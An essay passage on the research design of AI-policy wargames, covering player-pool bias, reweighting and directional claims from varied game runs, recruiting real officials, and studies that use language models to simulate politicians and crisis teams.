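Organisers should ask players about AI risk before the briefing, because a simulated catastrophe may change their answers. They should ask for a number, such as the probability that advanced AI causes human extinction this century, since a player who is "concerned about AI" may only be worried about jobs.

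*Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, by Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, reports that players of the nuclear game SIGNAL first fill in a survey on their age, gender, location, politics and expertise in national security. The survey covers more than most organisers publish about their players, but it omits the posts that players have held. Letchford and colleagues urge wargamers to agree on requirements and guidelines for experimental games, and a standard description of the players would be an easy place to start.

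In a game with twelve players, though, "Norwegian, former deputy minister, energy" may identify someone who took part on condition of anonymity. The organiser can combine several games in one table, but readers then can't see how the mix varied between runs, as it did at RAND. Reporting who played shows readers that a pool was skewed, but it doesn't show how much the skew changed the result or correct for it.

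### Running the same game with different pools

To measure that, an organiser has to change the players and keep everything else the same. In a minimal design for an AI game, officials, company staff, safety researchers and business students would play in separate groups. Every game would have the same rules, briefing and four teams (the American government, the Chinese government and two AI companies), and the organiser would assign players to teams at random. In half of each group's games, chosen at random, the organiser would tell the teams that inspectors could detect secret AI training. The organiser could then measure how this information changes each group's behaviour, as well as how each group behaves with and without it.

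Before play, each player would give their view of AI risk, say whether they personally would accept a pause, and predict what the real leader would do. The last question helps distinguish players who follow their own views from those who imitate a leader. A practice round without consequences, which SIGNAL's designers found valuable, would make slow learning less likely to look like poor judgement.

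The three views about stand-ins predict different patterns:

| View | Answering for themselves | Playing a role |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary players are good enough | Inspections change support by a similar amount in every pool | The same, though levels may differ |
| Experience changes decisions | Officials and company staff react differently from the others | They still do, even compared with people of similar age, education and views on AI |
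| The role overrides the person | The pools are far apart | The pools are close together in the same role, and choices differ widely between roles |

The first and third views both predict that once business students are playing, they will respond to inspections much as officials do. Only the answers from before the game can distinguish between these two views.

The main obstacle is the number of games required. If one pool agrees to a pause in 70 percent of games and another in 30 percent, the organiser needs about 24 games with each pool for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Four pools would need 96 games, more than twice as many as the Intelligence Rising facilitators ran in almost four years. Testing whether inspections affect the pools differently would take many more.

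A cheaper option is to have each player vote in secret after reading the briefing and before talking to her team. Two games of twelve players would give 24 votes. But these votes leave out the arguments within and between teams, which are the main reason for running a game instead of a survey, so it would be best to record the arguments as well as the votes.

Comparisons between groups of players also have to keep the game's format the same. SIGNAL's designers recruited national security staff and students for both a board game and an online version, but recruited paid online workers only for the online version. Anyone who compares all the workers with all the national security staff may therefore mistake an effect of the format for a difference between the groups.

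### Reweighting the results

An organiser who already has results from different pools can reweight them to match the people who would really decide. Suppose that teams reached an agreement in 7 of 10 games with mostly safety-minded players, and in 3 of 10 games with other players. That makes 10 agreements in 20 games, or 50 percent. But if only a tenth of real decision rooms resemble the first kind of game, the weighted sum is:

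0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 30% = 34%

The 50 percent figure was too high because safety-minded players filled half of the games but would fill only a tenth of the rooms where leaders make the real decisions.

The corrected figure has a 95 percent range of about 8 to 60 percent, because it depends mostly on the ten games with other players. It also assumes that one-tenth of real decision rooms resemble the safety-minded games, which is a guess. If the share were three-tenths, the estimate would be 42 percent.

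Reweighting can work well when the sample includes the kinds of people it is meant to represent. Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, reanalysed an experiment in Miami in which a ten-minute doorstep conversation reduced prejudice against transgender people. They reweighted the participants to resemble all adults in Florida, using traits such as age, religiosity and party. The estimate hardly changed but became less precise.

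The method assumes that no unmeasured trait affects both whether people take part and how they respond. In an AI game, fear of catastrophe could easily affect both. An organiser who didn't ask players about that fear before the game can't adjust for it afterwards, even if she adjusts carefully for age and education.

The method breaks down completely when no game contains anyone like a sitting leader. However the organiser chooses the weights in the example, the estimate will fall between 30 and 70 percent, because those are the only two rates she has observed. Now suppose that 10 percent of real decision rooms resemble the safety-minded games, 30 percent resemble the others, and 60 percent are run by leaders who are unlike anybody who played. If these leaders would reach an agreement at some unknown rate *r*, the overall rate is:

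0.1 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.6 × *r* = 16% + 0.6*r*

Since *r* could be anything from zero to 100 percent, the overall rate could be anything from 16 to 76 percent. Another hundred games with the same kinds of players would not narrow this range, because those games would provide no information about *r*.

Egami and Hartman treat a trait differently depending on whether it varies within the experiment. If some players have held high office and others haven't, the organiser can reweight by office. If none of them has, office becomes part of the context that separates the game from the real world, and the organiser has to assume that it affects decisions only through things she has measured, such as age or attitude to risk. Egami and Hartman point out that no general way of randomising an experiment can make this assumption true.

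### Claiming only the direction

An organiser may be able to say whether an effect would be positive or negative among leaders, even without knowing how large it would be. Egami and Hartman list four ways in which an experiment can differ from the situation it is meant to inform, which are the people, the treatment, the outcome and the context. All four would differ in the AI game with inspections. Students stand in for ministers, a paragraph in a briefing for foreigners walking through a data centre, and a classroom vote for a treaty. The context also differs because nobody in the room faces an election.

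The organiser would have to match or adjust for all of these differences to estimate the size of the real effect, but inferring its direction requires only the weaker assumption that it lies within the range of effects she has seen across deliberately varied versions of the game. Suppose inspections raise support for a pause by 4 percentage points among safety researchers, 8 among business students, 15 among company staff and 20 among officials. If the effect among sitting leaders is between 4 and 20 points, inspections make them more willing to pause, even though the organiser can't say by how much.

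These effects are estimates, so the safest approach is to require a statistically significant increase in every pool. Because one small pool could then prevent any conclusion, Egami and Hartman also propose testing whether the effect is positive in at least a given number of pools. Suppose the four p-values, from smallest to largest, are 0.004, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.20. The organiser multiplies them by 4, 3, 2 and 1, which gives 0.016, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.20. Two results are below 0.05, so she can claim an increase in at least two pools, but not in at least three.

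The range assumption may be wrong. Leaders with secrets to protect might see inspectors as spies and become less willing to sign, and this effect would not show up in a pool of business students. The organiser could guard against this by adding a pool likely to be even more suspicious than the leaders, such as retired intelligence officers. If inspections raise support even among them, the claim about leaders becomes much more believable.

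Paired experiments suggest that an effect often has the same direction in both groups. This was mostly true for State Department employees and the public, but not in Rosenzweig's experiment on political violence.

This approach also requires at least two versions of the game that differ in one feature, because a single agreement rate doesn't show whether that feature raises or lowers agreement.

### Recruiting real officials

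If real officials play, the organiser doesn't have to guess how students differ from them. Officials also know things a briefing leaves out, such as which department would block a plan and how long its lawyers would take.

A short game makes officials easier to recruit. Smith and colleagues designed RAND's exercises to take two hours and require no preparation, so that RAND could run them repeatedly with varied groups. The board version of SIGNAL, by comparison, took four hours. A two-hour game without preparation loses some realism, however, because a minister deciding whether to shut down part of the internet would normally have staff papers and advice from her own department.

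Even a successful organiser will probably recruit very few officials. If 8 of 11 favour an option, the 95 percent range for the share of similar officials who would favour it runs from about 39 to 94 percent. This range assumes the eleven answered independently, but officials around a table hear one another's views, and junior officials may defer to senior ones.

Serving officials may also recite current policy to avoid revealing their government's fallback position, so the organiser learns little that wasn't already public. Letchford and colleagues suggest that anonymous online play can reduce the influence of expectations about how someone from a particular organisation should act. Invented countries might help too. In Letchford and colleagues' early tests, even a superficial resemblance to a real country changed how people played. But an official won't be able to use her knowledge of China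 if she doesn't recognise it as the rival.

Former officials can usually speak more freely, but they no longer have the job. A deputy secretary who left in 2021 last read secret intelligence on AI before ChatGPT existed. She no longer has to persuade a president or protect her career, and she may have served a president whose views were very different from the current one's. If she now works for an AI company or a safety organisation, her new employer may influence her choices more than her old post does.

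Officials' time is scarce, so it is probably best spent checking how well students and safety researchers stand in for them. A dozen officials could vote secretly on the same questions as the other two groups. This would reveal any very large gap between the groups and show which questions students should not answer on officials' behalf.

### Simulating officials with language models

Researchers have also tried to replace elites, who can decline to take part, with language models. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) told models to act as individual members of the parliament. They gave the models each politician's name, age, country, party and similar details, along with anonymised speeches from the debate. Kreutner and colleagues compared the models' votes with 27,770 real votes by 710 politicians. For their main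 model, they chose one whose training had ended before the first of these votes, so it could not have memorised them.

The best version scored 0.793, where 1 is perfect and always predicting the most common vote scores 0.666. That closed about 38 percent of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score. It did worst on parties at the edges of the political spectrum, and it almost never predicted abstentions, which made up about 6 percent of the real votes.

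This is a respectable result for public votes, where a politician's national party was the best predictor. In a crisis over an escaped AI system, there would be no party line or speeches to base a prediction on. The weaker results at the political extremes would also matter a good deal if the leader came from one of them.

Lamparth and colleagues tested models on something closer to a crisis by having three OpenAI models simulate teams in the same Taiwan Strait game that their human experts played. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did. GPT-4 did so for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9. There were so few human teams that the comparison probably missed some real differences. The simulated players rarely disagreed with one another, even when the researchers told them to.

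Lamparth and colleagues found that changing the simulated players' backgrounds made no significant difference to their choices, even when everyone on a team was described as a strict pacifist or everyone as an aggressive sociopath. Models with this flaw can't correct for a skewed player pool, because they would make the same choices whoever they were simulating.

The models in both studies are at least two years old. Lamparth and colleagues expected more capable models to produce better discussions, but doubted that extra training would make their strategic preferences predictable.

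Simulated people can also be too consistent. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic Personas Distort the Structure of Human Belief Systems*, compared 28 models with a large survey of the American public and found that the simulated respondents' opinions on different issues were much more closely linked than real people's. A simulated cabinet might therefore lack a China hawk who also wants a pause in AI development, although such a person could decide whether a real cabinet accepts a deal.

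The evidence is more favourable for treatment effects. Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico* describes research in which GPT-4's predictions correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects of 476 experimental treatments. But those experiments were on the American public, and doubling every prediction would not change the correlation. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys (2025)* argues that models can stand in for experts when a shock disrupts the usual surveys. However, experts in those surveys make judgements about politics, whereas players in a game make decisions and face the consequences.

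Stanford HAI also describes a more modest use for simulated participants in pilot studies. An organiser could test a scenario on a model and fix confusing instructions before taking two hours of eleven officials' time.
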